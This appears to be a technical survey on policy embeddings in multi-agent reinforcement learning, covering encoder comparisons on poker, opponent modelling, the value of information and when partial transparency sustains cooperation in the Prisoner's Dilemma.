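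Herrmann and colleagues also proved that identifying a function from a known set can take exponentially fewer adaptive tests than fixed ones. The saving arises when each answer shows which test to run next. In the worst case, identifying one of n functions takes n − 1 tests with either method. Adaptive testing is relevant to the Prisoner's Dilemma when policies have long memories. A policy that depends on the last k rounds can face 4ᵏ different histories, or 1,024 for k = 5, so a short fixed list of tests covers only a small fraction of them.

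### A whole population in one network

Neural population learning sets the embedding first, then trains a policy conditioned on it. The method builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that repeatedly trains a new policy to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris et al., 2022) puts all the policies into one network, Π(a | o, σ). The vector σ gives a probability for each policy in the population, and the policy conditioned on σ trains against opponents drawn with those probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the first policy is fixed and mostly plays rock. The second policy's vector puts all its weight on the first, so the second policy learns to play paper, and the third learns scissors.

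The vector records which opponents a policy trains to beat, and the shared network turns that into actions. Anyone who has both can run the policy and see what it does in any situation, which amounts to full access. But only policies in the population have vectors. For an agent trained separately, the nearest vector could decode to a policy that behaves differently.

A reader also needs to know how to respond to the vector. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simplex Neural Population Learning* that ordinary population learning produces best responses to only a few mixtures of opponents. A player may therefore be unable to play optimally even if its opponent uses the same population and announces its strategy in advance. Their version also trains the network against randomly chosen mixtures. After this training, a policy given the opponent's mixture as input earned close to the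 best possible return in a small bidding game with cards.

### The poker comparison

Wang and colleagues tested several of these constructions on Kuhn and Leduc poker. Their main dataset consisted of 1,000 untrained networks with random weights, 500 for training the encoders and 500 for evaluating them. The default random initialisation produced networks that played much alike, so the researchers used a custom one that made play more varied. Two further datasets came from PSRO and from neural population learning.

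Besides the weight autoencoder, the functional encoder and Grover's encoder, they tested a contrastive trajectory encoder. It embeds two trajectories of each policy, played against different opponents, and minimises

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t)]

where zᵢ and zⱼ come from the same policy, the sum runs over all the other vectors in the batch, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and t is a constant that controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. With 16 policies in a batch, the encoder has to make each vector more similar to its partner than to the 30 vectors from other policies. Wang and colleagues did not test learned fingerprints, but they included a full table of each policy's action probabilities, which is in effect a fingerprint that uses every situation in the game as a test state.

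A linear predictor then estimated payoffs from the embeddings, either for one policy against an opponent that moves at random or for two policies against each other. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean squared error compared with always predicting the average payoff. Negative numbers mean the method did worse than this baseline.

| Input to the predictor | Kuhn, random opponent | Kuhn, pairs | Leduc, random opponent | Leduc, pairs |
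|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −16.9% | −6.9% | −10.3% | −3.6% |
| Weight autoencoder | 0.0% | −10.0% | 0.0% | −5.1% |
| Functional encoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Full table of probabilities | 71.9% | 78.0% | 22.0% | out of memory |
| Contrastive trajectory encoder | 71.1% | 47.2% | 27.8% | 8.6% |
| Grover's encoder | 72.4% | 51.6% | 32.3% | 18.7% |

None of the methods that start from weights did meaningfully better than the average. In every run, the functional encoder's errors against the random opponent were almost identical to those of the average, which suggests that its embeddings hardly differed between policies. I do not conclude from this that weight encoders cannot work.

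The encoders were trained on only 500 policies with more than 130,000 weights each, whereas *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* used 50,000 policies with roughly a hundredth as many weights each. Wang and colleagues also used plain networks as encoders, without designs that ignore the order of hidden units.

The full table was the best input for pairs in Kuhn poker, which shows that the policies' outputs do contain the information. In Leduc poker it did worse than the trajectory encoders, probably because a linear predictor with 2,808 inputs overfits when it has only a few hundred policies to learn from.

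The ranking changed when the task was to identify which of 500 agents had produced a trajectory. With five example trajectories per agent, a linear classifier was right 57.8% of the time in Leduc poker using the contrastive embeddings, and 38.9% using Grover's. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. In Kuhn poker the figures were 47.9% and 25.7%. (The trajectories must hold more than the moves of one hand. A hand of Kuhn poker can unfold in only 30 ways, so a classifier that saw a single hand could name at most 30 of the 500 agents.)

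So the contrastive encoder was better for identifying agents and Grover's was better for predicting their payoffs. Preliminary results on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks, show that embeddings can identify agents about equally well but differ widely in how well they predict payoffs. The contrastive embeddings identified 97.5% of agents and reduced the error in predicting payoffs against a random opponent by 9.0%, while Grover's identified 95.8% and reduced that error by 48.5%. For pairs, the reductions were nearly equal, at 43.0% for the contrastive embeddings and 45.3% for Grover's.

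Wang and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective discards useful information because it compares the angles between vectors but ignores their lengths, while Grover's imitation objective preserves the action probabilities that determine payoffs. A simpler reason to expect a gap, which also applies to the triplet loss, is that habits that hardly affect the score still help to identify an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reader could recognise a partner by how often it defects at random and still not know whether it retaliates. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) addresses this gap directly, although for a single agent, by proposing an embedding from which separate networks must recover both the policy's actions and its expected rewards.

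Two results limit the conclusions we can draw from the main table. On the PSRO policies in Kuhn poker, the contrastive encoder reduced the error by only about 20% on both payoff tasks, so the differences that affect payoffs may be harder to detect between trained policies than between random ones. The vectors from neural population learning reduced the error against a random opponent by just 5.7% in Kuhn and 14.6% in Leduc, even though each vector, together with the shared network, completely determines a policy. These last two figures come from a different population and are not directly comparable with the others, but they show that a vector can determine a policy without making its payoffs easy to predict.

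### What makes a supplied vector credible

In these experiments, the same researchers owned the policies and ran the encoder, so nobody had a reason to falsify a vector. When agents have different owners, the owners first need to settle who runs the encoder. The modelled agent's side could send any vector it likes if it ran the encoder itself. The reader's side would need access to the policy, but not necessarily to the weights, because methods based on test inputs also work on black boxes, as Han and colleagues note. The modelled agent's owner can therefore answer queries and keep the network private. A third party that both sides trust could also run the encoder.

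The encoded policy must also be the one that plays. An owner could answer the test inputs with one network and enter another in the game. Even a single network might treat test inputs as a special case, particularly if they began as random noise and look unlike anything in a real game. It is probably safest for a host to load one frozen copy of each network, encode it and run the game with that same copy.

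Suppose that two agents play a single round, and each can adopt the rule of cooperating only if the other's vector describes the same rule. The first agent's vector is certain to be accurate. The second's is accurate with probability q, and otherwise a defector plays in place of the agent it describes. The first agent earns 3q on average if it follows the rule, and 1 if it always defects, because a partner that follows the rule sees the defection in the first agent's vector and defects too. Following the rule is therefore better when q is above 1/3.

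That threshold is low, but q depends on incentives. An owner who can swap policies unnoticed earns 4 instead of 3 by sending the vector of a conditional cooperator and then defecting. If swapping is easy, the reader should expect it, and q falls below the threshold.

Even an honest agent's vector can become slightly out of date with each training update. Freezing the policy during play or encoding it again after each update avoids this. Re-encoding takes little compute for a fingerprint of a few hundred test states. A policy with memory can still change its behaviour during a game without making its vector wrong. For example, tit-for-tat switches from cooperation to defection when its partner defects, but the rule it follows stays the same.

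Timing matters because an agent that sees the other's vector first may still be free to choose its own policy. Against an unconditional cooperator, it would defect and earn 4. Against an agent that will read its final vector and cooperate only with conditional cooperators, it does better to become a conditional cooperator itself, earning 3 instead of 1. Being read first is therefore not dangerous if the agent can respond to the policy the other finally chooses. Releasing both vectors at once, after both policies are frozen, removes the asymmetry.

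If a policy takes the other agent's vector as an input, its behaviour depends on a vector that may not exist yet. The encoder can avoid this problem by including sample vectors among its test inputs, such as one that describes a defector and one that describes a conditional cooperator. It then encodes the policy's rule for responding to vectors, so neither agent has to wait for the other. Credible vectors still do not guarantee cooperation. In a library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

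An embedding inferred from play avoids most of these problems, because the reader can compute it without trusting a supplier. Faking it also requires an agent to give up points. To build a record of cooperation, the agent has to cooperate, which earns it one point less in each round than defecting would, whatever its partner does in that round. An agent that supplies a false vector loses nothing unless someone detects it. But the inferred embedding describes only past behaviour in the situations that arose.

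In a repeated game, the reader can check the supplied vector against the agent's behavior, but only in situations that come up. For example, an unconditional cooperator could send tit-for-tat's vector to discourage exploitation. If the reader believed the vector, it would cooperate in every round and never discover that the agent doesn't retaliate against defection.

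## How much does an embedding help against opponents that do not react to being read?

Suppose that the embedding is accurate and that the opponents' policies are fixed. An opponent may still respond to the reader's moves, as tit-for-tat does, but it follows the same rule whether or not anyone has read it. The benefit of the embedding is then the value of information, which is the best average payoff the reader can get with the embedding minus the best it can get without it:

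V = E_z[max_π E(R | π, z)] − max_π E(R | π)

R is the reader's payoff per round. In the first term, the reader picks its policy π after seeing z. In the second, it must pick one policy for the whole pool of opponents. V is never negative, because the reader can always ignore z. The concept goes back to Howard's *Information value theory* (1966), and *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) is a recent application to reinforcement learning.

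### Half cooperators, half tit-for-tat

Take a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which half of the opponents always cooperate and the other half play tit-for-tat. The reader's payoffs per round are:

| Reader's rule | vs. always cooperate | vs. tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect on everyone | 4 | about 1 | about 2.5 |
| Choose by type | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

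A reader that had to treat all opponents alike would cooperate and earn 3 points a round, so knowing an opponent's type adds 0.5. As in the ten-round games, the gain comes from defecting against the unconditional cooperators, who lose 3 points a round. The tit-for-tat players get 3 with or without the embedding.

But a reader without the embedding doesn't have to treat everyone alike, because it can find out the type for itself. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. In that second round an unconditional cooperator still cooperates, while a tit-for-tat player defects. From the third round on, the reader can play exactly as if it had the embedding. The test costs it this much:

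| Opponent | First two rounds with the test | First two rounds with the embedding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 |

The embedding saves the reader only a one-time loss, which averages 1.5 points. That is 0.15 points a round over ten rounds and 0.0015 points a round over a thousand.

The result changes if GRIM, which never forgives a defection, replaces tit-for-tat in the pool. Testing then ends cooperation for good with half of the opponents, so a reader that tests everyone averages about 2.5 a round, compared with 3 if it doesn't test. The embedding is therefore worth the full 0.5 a round however long the game lasts. It carries the same information in both pools, but with GRIM the reader can't get that information another way without losing more than it gains.

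*Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the same trade-off. An agent that knows its opponent's parameters can treat the repeated game as an ordinary single-agent decision problem, while one that doesn't has to explore the opponent's strategy and earn points at the same time. The paper's method plans for this uncertainty in advance. Over 300 rounds it earned significantly more than Q-learning, a standard algorithm that has no model of the opponent, but it did worse against one opponent, scoring 596 points to Q-learning's 659. *The Art of War* (2014) also relies on the history of play alone. Its "information players" work out which strategy they face and respond to it. They can invade populations of essentially all well-known strategies that remember one round, and they learn to cooperate with one another.

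### Learning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, trained agents against a collection of hand-coded strategies. Some agents encoded the history of moves with a recurrent network, others used one of two small transformers, and a simpler baseline received only summary features such as cooperation rates. The study also compared three levels of identity information: none (blind), the opponent's family of strategies (family-aware) and its exact identity (oracle). It uses "value of information" to mean the average reward gap between an agent and a chosen reference, so the value depends on the reference as well as on the information.

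With equal training, the recurrent agent consistently did better than both transformers, which added almost nothing to the summary features. Its advantage came mostly from games against opponents that retaliate or adapt. The transformers did better against strategies that look for patterns in their opponent's play. Tit-for-tat, which learns nothing and remembers only one round, scored close to the recurrent agent's average and above both transformers.

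The study concludes that this sharply limits what a learned network contributes to the task, which seems right for the networks it tested. Knowing the opponent's identity could still be valuable, because tit-for-tat earns one point a round less than it could against every unconditional cooperator. A network that hasn't learned to exploit these cooperators misses the same point, so it scores about the same as tit-for-tat.

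A clearer negative result comes from *Knowing one's opponents*, a bachelor's project at Delft in which Van der Toorn and Yorke-Smith tried to replicate Papoudakis and Albrecht's Prisoner's Dilemma example. In that example, an agent plays 25-round games against either a constant defector or tit-for-tat. They ran several configurations at least ten times each, with 4,000 games per run. On average, an ordinary agent without the embedding did as well as the agent with it, or better. The agent with the embedding played more randomly, and its embeddings of different opponents overlapped, whereas those in the original paper were clearly separate.

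The embedding could add almost nothing in this game. The payoffs are those of the running example with one point subtracted from every cell. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 50 against a tit-for-tat opponent and −1 against the defector, an average of 24.5, which the study treats as optimal. An agent told the opponent's type in advance would avoid losing only the one point to the defector in the first round, or half a point per game on average. The ordinary agent observed the outcome of the previous round, which is all it needed to play tit-for-tat.

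The encoder may also have been at a disadvantage. The Delft version trained it only on the reward signal and left out the task Papoudakis and Albrecht had used, reconstructing the opponent's actions. Van der Toorn and Yorke-Smith had little time for tuning, and some of their settings produced agents that always defected or never settled on a policy.

Another test paired a trained agent with an opponent that always cooperates, which it had not met in training. The agent cooperated in every round and so earned one point less per round than it could have. An embedding inferred from that play could not have corrected the mistake, because neither agent had defected.

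### Opponents that switch without warning

The evidence from larger games is more favourable. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported early on that a network that also encoded observations of the opponent did better than a standard one in simulated soccer and a trivia game. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, ran a harder test. Their method, Transformer Against Opponent (TAO), learns entirely from recorded games and works in three stages:

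- An encoder learns to embed the opponents' trajectories. Its training combines imitation with a contrastive task, much as Grover and colleagues' training did.
- A second transformer sees pieces of an opponent's trajectories, as embedded by the encoder, and learns to predict the actions of a policy that approximates the best response to that opponent.
- During play, all the weights stay fixed. A window keeps the opponent's most recent games, and the agent adapts only because the contents of the window change.

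In the tests, the opponent switched policy every 50 games over 2,500 games, and the agent received no signal of the switch. One environment was a small soccer game, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the other, two agents had to reach a target without revealing to an opponent which of two landmarks it was. The opponents were split into known and new in two different ways, and the table gives average returns for one of these splits.

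| Method | Soccer, known opponents | Soccer, new opponents | Hidden target, known opponents | Hidden target, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| TAO without the first stage | 0.46 | 0.52 | 69.3 | 81.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| He and colleagues, mixture version | 0.15 | 0.38 | 94.2 | 20.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

New opponents were not necessarily stronger or weaker than known ones, so comparisons are safer within a column than across columns. Prompt-DT adapts using only the controlled agent's own past games. It nearly matched TAO against known opponents in soccer but did far worse against new ones, especially in the hidden-target game. Training the encoder separately helped a little in soccer and a lot in the hidden-target game. With the other division of opponents, separate training raised the return against new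 soccer opponents from 0.42 to 0.65.

These comparisons measure how much a better embedding helps, but not V, because every agent had some information about its opponent. Jing and colleagues also found that removing the contrastive task hurt performance more than removing imitation, and they suggest that telling opponents apart matters more for choosing a response than being able to simulate them. This is plausible when the agent has already learned a good response to each known opponent and only needs to recognise which one it faces.

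Under idealised assumptions, TAO is also provably equivalent to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one policy at random from its current beliefs about the opponent and plays the best response to it. If the opponent is one of the known ones, the beliefs converge on policies that act as it does in the recorded situations. The proof doesn't cover how much the agent loses before then. In the pool of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, half of the time it would start by guessing "always cooperate" and therefore defect for the whole game. Against tit-for-tat, it would then lose 17 points over ten rounds, earning 13 instead of 30, whereas a single test defection would have lost it only 2.

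### How varied the opponents are

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from the choice of opponents. Suppose that a fraction q of the pool always cooperates, the rest play tit-for-tat, and the reader can't run a test. Cooperating with everyone earns 3, defecting on everyone earns about 1 + 3q, and choosing by type earns 3 + q. The value of the embedding is therefore

V = min(q, 2 − 2q)

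An embedding helps most when two thirds of the pool always cooperate, where it gains the reader two thirds of a point a round. It gains nothing when all the opponents are of one type. Variety among opponents makes the embedding useful only if it changes the reader's best response. For example, if each opponent cooperates at random with a different fixed probability, the reader should defect against all of them, so the embedding doesn't help.

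*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained some sets of opponents in the predator-prey and food-gathering games with an extra objective that made their policies differ. The performance gaps between modelling methods generally widened as the opponents became more diverse. Only one method did worse than having no opponent model, in predator-prey with the least diverse opponents, where an accurate model could help least.

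### What the reader can find out for itself

An embedding also helps less if the reader soon learns the same thing from play. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested this with language models that wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent program. Each model had five rounds and could revise its program after seeing each round's results. It received either the rules of the game alone, a reconstruction of the opponent's source code based on the opponent's behaviour, or the actual source code, which contains everything that an embedding of the opponent could.

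All five models won most often with the source code and least often with only the rules. The differences were small overall for GPT-5, the strongest model. The source code gave GPT-5 a large advantage in the first round, but that advantage shrank towards zero as the model learned from its results. The advantage persisted for weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, because they barely improved from round to round without the code.

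Rahmani and colleagues also report that models gained more from the code where they had won less without it, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.81. This is weaker evidence than the round-by-round results because they calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without the code, so chance variation in that rate would produce a negative correlation by itself.

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) varied how much the reader could see. Two players competed for seven pieces of food in a maze, and a transformer gave one of them a heatmap of where its opponent was probably heading. The table shows how many more pieces that player collected than an agent without the heatmap, using the training method that worked reliably for both. The last column shows the difference when the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros during play.

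| Opponent | Visibility | With heatmap | Heatmap set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker from training | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Food-seeker from training | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Tracker that blocks the reader | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker that blocks the reader | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The agent relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. Against the tracker, the heatmap gave almost no advantage. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a tracker targets the agent itself, so the agent learns little from a prediction of the target. On a second map, where food was plentiful, the advantage was also small wherever the ordinary agent trained well, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby. Each setting had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

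Part of the measured advantage also came from a weak baseline, because the heatmap summarised a history of observations that the ordinary agent never saw. When both agents received a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the advantage against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with good visibility, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with poor visibility.

### Stale embeddings

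An embedding can also be wrong because the opponent has changed since it was encoded. Suppose the vector indicates the correct type with probability r in the half-and-half pool, and the reader can't run a test. When the vector indicates an unconditional cooperator, defecting earns 1 + 3r on average and cooperating earns 3, so the reader should act on the vector only if r is above 2/3. Above that point the vector is worth 1.5r − 1 a round, which is 0.35 at 90% accuracy. Below it the vector is worth nothing, and a reader that learned to trust accurate vectors and still trusts stale ones would do worse than a reader with no vector.

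This is the policy drift that Lin and colleagues warn about, and it is hard to avoid when all the agents are learning. In a master's dissertation, *Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Santosh (2024) added embeddings to agents that trained alongside one another. In the first comparison, over five tasks, agents with embeddings earned equal or lower returns than agents without them. A different training loss for the encoder narrowed the gap, and in a more complex combat task the embeddings helped slightly. The encoder's errors in predicting observations and rewards fell and then levelled off, but its errors in predicting actions tended to rise during training, which Santosh attributes to the agents' changing policies. Returns still improved, so out-of-date embeddings didn't stop the agents from learning.

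The problem is milder for TAO because its opponent changes only every 50 games. After each change, the window still contains games against the previous opponent until new ones replace them.

### Readers that ignore the vector

A reader can also fail to use a good embedding. When Petran and Edelkamp trained the heatmap and the player together from scratch, the early heatmaps were no better than noise. The player's network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely started using them after they had improved. Training the heatmap model first on recorded games solved this.

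Replacing the embedding during play, as Grover and colleagues did with another opponent's vector, shows whether a reader uses it. The same test can reveal a benefit that doesn't come from information about the opponent. With a less reliable training method, the ordinary food-gathering agent often learned badly. On the map with plentiful food and poor visibility, the agent with the heatmap then led by 0.57 pieces, and still by 0.53 with the heatmap set to zero. Almost all of that lead came from more stable training rather than from knowing the opponent.

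In the Delft experiment, ignoring the embedding may have been close to the right response. Knowing the opponent could help so little that training barely pushed the encoder to separate the opponents or the agent to use the embedding.

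## When can a partial view of a policy sustain cooperation in equilibrium?

Suppose each agent's owner chooses its policy knowing that the other agent will see an embedding of it. Defecting can then carry a penalty even in a single round, because it may show in the embedding and lead the other agent to defect too. Cooperation is an equilibrium if this penalty is large enough that neither owner gains by switching to another policy.

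### Catching defectors often enough

Let each agent cooperate unless the embedding flags the other as a defector. The embedding flags agents that always defect with probability q, and it wrongly flags agents that follow this rule with probability f. An agent gets 3 points whenever the other cooperates and keeps 1 point whenever it defects itself. When both follow the rule, each therefore earns

3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f

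An agent that switches to always defecting earns

3(1 − q) + 1 = 4 − 3q

Following the rule is at least as good as defecting when 3q − 2f ≥ 1, where q is the probability that the embedding flags a defector and f is the probability of a false alarm. With no false alarms, the embedding has to catch only a third of defectors. With f = 0.1, q must reach 0.4. The threat to defect against a flagged agent is credible because defecting is the better move in a single round.

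This condition tests only one deviation, always defecting. An agent could also defect some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability x against partners it hasn't flagged, and the embedding flags it with probability φ(x). It gains (1 − f)x from the extra defections and loses 3(φ(x) − f) because its partner defects more often. No such deviation pays if, for every x,

φ(x) ≥ f + (1 − f)x/3

Setting x = 1 gives the original condition. An embedding can meet that condition and still fail for smaller x. For example, it might identify every agent that always defects but fail to distinguish agents that cooperate at least half the time from rule-followers, with f = 0.1. Always defecting then earns 1 point and following the rule earns 2.8, but defecting half the time earns 3.25.

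*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) derives a similar condition for players who believe that, if they switch to defection, the other player will notice with probability q and defect too. Each player also assigns probability β to the other intending to cooperate. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, switching saves c but lowers the chance of the other's cooperation from β to (1 − q)β. Cooperating is therefore rational exactly when qβb ≥ c. In the running example, b is 3 and c is 1, so qβ must be at least 1/3. If β is 0.8, q must be at least about 0.42.

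Cooperation here depends on how likely a player thinks the other is to notice a change of mind, even if that belief is wrong. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see a change of mind. In one experiment they cite, 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and 63% when they didn't. This fits the model, since a player can't influence a choice that the other has already made. In a shorter version of *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) also cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. A reinforcement learning agent is less likely to keep such a mistaken belief, because it sometimes defects while exploring and its rewards then reflect the true detection rate.

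### Changes that the embedding does not show

An owner who knows how the encoder works can look for a policy that defects but has a cooperator's embedding. Duclaux and colleagues call switching to such a policy an undetectable deviation. In their definition, a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that takes whatever action the player wants but looks the same to the other player as the original. This must be possible for every program the player might submit and every signal it might receive about the other player.

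They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises over programs) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game. To see why, suppose two programs cooperate with each other. One player switches to a program that looks the same to the other program but defects on the signal it is receiving. The other program's input hasn't changed, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched earns 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

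One such player is enough to rule out cooperation. That player must defect in any pure equilibrium, so the other would earn 0 by cooperating but can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting.

An embedding can fail to sustain cooperation if it does not capture how a policy responds to the input it receives in the game. Suppose a host describes each policy by its answers to 200 test inputs that look like random noise. In the game, each agent receives the other's vector of answers, which is not one of the test inputs. An owner can train a policy to defect when it receives a conditional cooperator's vector, while keeping all 200 answers the same. The embedding stays the same even though the policy's action in the game has changed. If both owners can do this, the embedding supports no more cooperation than no information at all, even if it predicts payoffs in ordinary play very well.

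Cooperation can be an equilibrium even when many networks share the same vector, as long as they all take the same action in the situations that matter for cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, deviations are undetectable only if every signal is shared by at least two programs, one that cooperates and one that defects. A huge number of neural networks share any given short vector, but compression alone doesn't guarantee that they include both kinds.

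Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters defection only if agents can't distinguish the test inputs from the real ones. When they can't, very little testing is enough, and one realistic input can deter defection better than 200 artificial ones. Suppose the host tests each agent on one secret input, drawn at random from those that cooperators really face, and flags the agent if it defects. An agent that defects on a fraction x of these inputs fails the test with probability x, which is three times the x/3 needed to deter it.

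### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also computed how much information eight simple programs need to cooperate. They used the payoffs from the running example, with one point subtracted from every cell. Each program receives a belief about which of the eight it faces, with more weight on programs similar to the true opponent. One version measures similarity by how often two programs act alike against the eight, and the other by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

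The transparency level, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits. A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α, the caution parameter, to opponents with which it would be willing to cooperate. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

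| Caution α | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs needed more transparency. Programs that required certainty could sustain cooperation only with full transparency, because at any lower level the belief assigns some probability to every program, including the one that always defects. The thresholds are sharp because each program always produces the same belief about itself. With the behavioural signal and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, and full cooperation became possible at t = 0.48.

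The amount of information in a signal doesn't alone determine whether it can sustain cooperation, because two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty but distinguish different pairs of programs. Cooperation required less transparency with the code signal at low caution, but less with the behavioural signal at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time.

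I wouldn't apply these numbers to neural networks, because they come from eight handwritten programs that all had the same caution level. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer to it. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency, so there was no longer a single threshold.

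Their results for full transparency show that cooperation can be sustained without every agent reading the others. In one fully cooperative equilibrium, players choose an unconditional cooperator two thirds of the time and a program that cooperates only with proven cooperators one third of the time. With the running payoffs, a constant defector earns 4 against the unconditional cooperators and 1 against the conditional ones, an average of 3, which is no more than it would earn by cooperating. If only a fraction r of partners read embeddings, and each of these catches a defector with probability q, the condition for sustaining cooperation without false alarms becomes rq ≥ 1/3.

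### Cooperating with similar agents

An agent may not need access to the other's policy if it has a measure of how similar the two policies are. In the games studied in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each owner submits a policy whose only input is a number, the perceived difference between the two policies. A difference function computes this number from both policies, possibly with noise. The simplest useful policy cooperates if the perceived difference is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

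Suppose each agent perceives the difference as |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, neither agent ever perceives a difference above 1, so both always cooperate and earn 3. Now let the first agent lower its threshold by d, where d is at most 1/2:

- The true difference between the policies is now d.
- The first agent cooperates if d + Z ≤ 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d.
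- The other agent cooperates if d + Z ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − d.
- The first agent earns 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d.

If the first agent lowers its threshold by d, it gains 2d by defecting more often but loses 3d because the other agent also defects more often. If d is greater than 1/2, the first agent always defects and earns less than 2.5. Raising its threshold by d doesn't help either, because it would still always cooperate while the other agent would cooperate with probability 1 − d. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1.

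Any shared threshold θ between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which the agents cooperate with probability θ and earn 1 + 2θ each. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both agents always defect, and that is an equilibrium too.

The shape of the noise affects how much cooperation is possible. Bell-curve noise has no upper limit, so an agent can always cooperate only by ignoring the signal, and then its partner would gain by defecting. When cooperating gives the other player 2 points instead of 3, the shared threshold can't be above the peak of the curve, so agents cooperate at most half the time. With the running payoffs, they can cooperate up to about 95% of the time.

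The scale of the noise doesn't matter in this example, because owners can scale their thresholds to match. Tampering is more harmful. If each agent can force the other's reading to zero with probability 1 − p, always defecting earns 4 − 3p against two thresholds of 1, so full cooperation requires p to be at least 1/3.

By a folk theorem in the paper, an outcome can be an equilibrium under some difference function exactly when it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself, which is 1 point here. A signal that is either 0 or 1 is enough to support every outcome that full transparency allows. The proof uses one policy for each player and a difference function that returns 0 if both players submit exactly those policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the outcome when the signal is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. This function detects every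 deviation without false alarms, which a learned encoder is unlikely to do.

The folk theorem also allows lopsided outcomes. One agent could always cooperate while the other cooperates two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 2 and 3.33. A uniqueness theorem rules these out as the best equilibria if the difference function meets three conditions:

- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
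- Swapping the two policies, or the two agents that receive the readings, makes no difference.
- An agent can look as different as possible from the other while playing any strategy it likes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and other symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, both players then earn the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. This is mainly because a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

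The symmetry condition matters even when the policies are identical. Suppose only one agent's readings are unreliable, and it defects on a false alarm with probability ε. It earns 3 + ε, while the other earns 3 − 3ε. Because the agent with the worse information does better, its owner has little reason to improve its readings.

### Using the distance between two embeddings

The distance between two embeddings, ‖z₁ − z₂‖, can serve as the difference signal. It is always symmetric, but the encoder still has to make it small for similar policies and large for different ones.

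The encoder should place copies of a policy very close together. If it is deterministic and takes the policies themselves as input, the distance between copies is exactly zero. If it takes recorded play instead, two episodes from the same agent give different vectors, and this variation acts as noise. The encoder should also place policies close together when their differences don't matter. An encoder that separates networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, or reciprocators with different harmless habits, would cause false alarms between agents that ought to cooperate.

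The distance also has to grow quickly enough when an agent defects more. A change that raises an agent's defection rate by x must raise its partner's by at least x/3. Whether it does depends on both the encoder and how sharply the partner's policy reacts to distance.

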